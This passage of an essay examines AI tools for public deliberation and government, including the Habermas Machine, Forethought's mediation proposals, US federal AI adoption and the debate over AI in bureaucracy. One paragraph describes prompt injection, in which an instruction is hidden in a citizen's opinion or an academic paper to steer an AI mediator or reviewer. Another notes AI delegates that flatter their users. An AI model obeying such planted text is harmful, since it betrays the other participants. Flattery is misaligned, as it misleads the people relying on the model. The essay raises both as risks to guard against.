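Taiwan's government does not have to adopt what a deliberation recommends. In the early years of vTaiwan, the government agreed either to reflect the consensus in its proposals or to explain why it would not, according to an article quoted in *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* Such a commitment leaves elected politicians in charge but makes it harder for them to quietly ignore the result.

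### The Habermas Machine

Polis counts votes on statements but doesn't take account of voters' reasons. Language models can read those reasons too. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published experiments with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*.

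Participants worked in small groups on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted possible group statements, for example 32 of them, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as ballots and combined them with a voting method that compares statements in pairs. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves, criticised the winner and received a revised version. Each question took about 15 minutes.

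The simulated election explains how the system can find a compromise. Suppose that five people consider lowering the voting age for all elections (A), keeping it at 18 (B), or lowering it only for local elections (C). The second model predicts these rankings:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | A | B |

Only one person likes C best, but C wins because it beats both A and B by three votes to two. If the fifth person preferred A to C, A would win instead. The method selects a compromise only when a majority prefers it to each alternative.

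*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a small advantage over the 50% expected if both were equally good. The difference in speed was much larger, since the machine wrote its statements in seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) review these results in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Groups were less divided after the discussion than before it. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight. Several of these researchers built the system, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. They also mention a case that shows why speed matters. The United States reformed how it allocates donated kidneys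 after consulting patients, doctors and the public. Many of those affected praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

Later research has raised doubts about whether people want an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany in which some groups were less willing to take part when told that AI would be involved. Participants did not get to try such a system, which might have changed their minds. But if people who distrust AI stay away from a consultation about AI, its results will be biased on the question officials want to ask.

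Participants might also try to cheat by hiding an instruction to the model inside an opinion, such as an order to ignore everybody else. Academics have already hidden instructions in their papers to get better reviews from AI systems. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* therefore treats everything citizens write as a possible means of attack.

A more basic objection is that agreement may be the wrong aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the critic Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. People can also endorse a statement because it is vague. If a group agrees that "powerful AI needs proper oversight", the minister still doesn't know whether to require audits or licences, and might have learned more from a clear account of the disagreement.

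### Fast facilitation and automated negotiation

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes similar tools for groups that have to reach decisions, such as committees, companies and governments. The first is fast facilitation. An AI system would interview between 3 and 300 people privately, map where they agree and disagree, and do background research. It would then propose a decision and revise it until most people could accept it. If each interview took ten minutes, one human facilitator would need almost 17 hours to interview 100 people, while an AI system could interview them all at once.

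Forethought considers this technically feasible, partly because the Habermas Machine already did something similar with older models. Automated negotiation is harder. Each side's AI delegate would learn what that side wanted, and a neutral AI mediator would look for a deal without revealing either side's secrets.

Suppose a developer and a safety agency are negotiating how long to delay a new model. The developer would accept up to 60 days, and the agency needs at least 40. Neither wants to reveal its limit, because the other side would then insist on it. A mediator that knew both limits could propose 50 days immediately.

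However, the developer could do better by lying. If it claimed that its limit was 45 days, the mediator would propose about 43. But if the agency also lied and asked for at least 55, the mediator would see no possible deal and the negotiation would fail, even though any delay between 40 and 60 days would have suited both. Forethought acknowledges that mathematical theorems show a mediator cannot always make honesty the best strategy without giving up many good deals, although it may be able to reduce the benefit of lying or make lies harder to plan.

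The delegates would also need to be trustworthy. Forethought says that nobody yet knows how to make an AI system reliably serve a person's real interests rather than tell them what they like to hear, and that today's systems are not secure enough for high-stakes negotiations. Such tools could also help the wrong people cooperate. Companies could use confidential mediators to fix prices, and a small group could use them to plan a coup. Forethought therefore recommends starting with minor decisions, such as the temperature of an office.

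*Habermolt* (2026) applies the idea of delegates to public deliberation. An AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but citizens still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes AI representatives that would do this for them. That would let busy people take part, but the government would then receive a model's estimate of what its citizens believe. Citizens who never read the discussion would also miss the chance to change their minds, which is one of the main reasons to deliberate instead of holding a poll.

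### AI use in the US government

Governments could also use AI for their own work. Advocates of faster adoption argue that agencies will otherwise be unable to supervise companies that use AI everywhere. A regulator whose staff read documents by hand, for instance, could not keep up with a company whose AI systems make thousands of changes a day. An agency that delays may also have to adopt AI during a crisis, with little time for testing.

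The US government listed 3,611 uses of AI on 13 April 2026, of which 1,818 were in operation or in trials, according to *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. The total was 69% higher than in 2024 and five times the 2023 figure, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). But five large agencies accounted for more than half of the uses, and where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60% were still in trials or at an earlier stage.

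The inventory counts a tool for ten people the same as a tool for ten thousand, so these figures don't measure how much work AI does. Agencies fill in the inventory themselves, and some of the growth probably reflects clearer reporting instructions. Many of the uses concern health care, benefits or law enforcement, so the inventory is weak evidence about how quickly the government could respond to a dangerous AI model.

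Brookings gives better evidence of inertia when it describes the constraints on agencies, which have to start planning a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow 32-fold in those 18 months, so agencies have to request money for systems whose abilities they can hardly predict. Expertise is scarce too. Between the start of 2025 and the report's publication in April 2026, the federal government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required knowledge of AI.

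Faster adoption also has dangers. Agencies classified 445 of the uses as high-impact, meaning that AI is the main basis for decisions with serious consequences for people. More than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation lacked some of the information about safeguards that the White House budget office requires. An agency that relies on a company's model for its daily work may also hesitate to order that company to switch it off.

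### Caputo and Broughel on AI in the bureaucracy

In 2026 Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argued that bureaucracy would survive powerful AI and might grow. In his definition, bureaucracy is how a large society gathers information, thinks problems through, makes decisions and keeps a memory of them, and he expects AI to improve all four. He also thinks AI could make agencies easier to scrutinise by helping outsiders follow how officials reached a decision.

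The economist James Broughel replied that Caputo had described what agencies could do with AI but not what they would want to do. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), Broughel argues that officials often settle a question outside the public procedure and then use the procedure to justify the answer. An agency that has already decided to approve a product could have an AI system write a thorough reply to every objection, which would make the file look better without changing the decision. Caputo summarizes this criticism as "scrutability theater".

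Broughel also expects AI to damage public comments on proposed rules, one of the channels through which agencies learn. A detailed comment used to take expert knowledge and often a lawyer's time, so its quality suggested that the sender had a stake in the rule and something to say about it. AI makes such comments almost free to produce. Even before AI could do this, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal internet rules were fabricated, according to New York's attorney general.

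Suppose an agency receives 100 informed comments and 100 empty ones, and its staff have time to read all 200. If AI raises the number of empty comments to 10,000 and makes them look just as expert, a random sample of 200 will contain about two informed comments. Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot recognise a good car won't pay for one, so owners of good cars stop selling. Officials who cannot recognise informed comments may discount every comment, and experts will then stop writing them.

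An agency could use AI to remove duplicates and check factual claims, which would help a great deal with the crudest mass submissions. But the agency would still find it hard to tell whether a plausible story about a hospital's experience with a model came from someone who worked there.

Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks AI could create some of those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could themselves use it to examine agencies' decisions. For instance, a judge's staff could use AI to search a 50,000-page file for evidence the agency ignored.

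This answer is plausible for courts, which can already strike down a rule if an agency overlooked an important objection. It works less well for Congress, whose members may not want to criticise an agency that their own party runs. It also depends on the file containing the real reasons. Evidence on whether agencies listen today is mixed. Broughel cites a Government Accountability Office survey in which almost all of 52 federal offices said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. The offices were reporting on themselves, however, and the study of 854 federal rules found that agencies often discussed comments without changing the binding text.

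### What every summary leaves out

Even a well-meaning agency would lose information by relying on AI. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compare AI models to markets and bureaucracies. All three let large numbers of strangers coordinate by simplifying information. A baker can see from the price of wheat that it has become scarcer, but not whether the cause was a drought or a war. Employment statistics also simplify, so they don't show the robots in Liu's warehouse. A language model that summarises 10,000 comments has to leave out most of their content.

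According to information theory, a summary written only from a report cannot contain more information about the original events than the report did. A better model may select more useful details, but it cannot restore what the report omitted. If a developer never tells the government about a failed safety test, no tool for reading the developer's documents will reveal it unless other evidence points to it. Better summaries therefore do little about the strongest part of premise 3, that companies hold most of the facts about frontier AI.

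Unlike a printed briefing, AI can go back to the original documents when a minister asks a question the briefing's author did not expect. Less information is therefore lost permanently, provided that the minister realises what to ask.

### Whether decision-makers gain any time

The attention of senior decision-makers is often the tightest constraint, and most of these tools are better at collecting and processing information than at freeing that attention. AI could change how long decision-makers need to read reports and settle problems. The cabinet with 60 hours a month for new problems, for example, needed an hour to read each report and ten to settle each problem.

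| Situation | Reports | Hours spent reading | Hours left | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| AI summaries take 15 minutes each | 40 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Senders also use AI and write four times as many reports | 160 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Facilitation also halves the time needed to settle a problem | 160 | 40 | 20 | 4 |

Summaries help only until senders respond by sending more material. If each problem takes ten hours to settle, ministers could settle no more than six a month even if they read nothing, so the time each decision takes matters more in the long run. A tool that brings them a proposal most of the affected groups already accept could save hours of bargaining, while another 300-page account of public opinion would take up more of their time.

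Taiwan's assembly avoided some of this competition for attention because the ministry had asked the question itself. The ministry had a use for the answer, and the week it met the AI companies it was also becoming the regulator of large advertising platforms. If citizens had organised the same discussion on their own and sent the ministry the results, an official would first have had to decide to read them.

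Ministers could save the most time by letting an AI system choose which reports they see. But whoever configured that system would strongly influence the agenda, and if every department used the same model, they could all miss the same warning.
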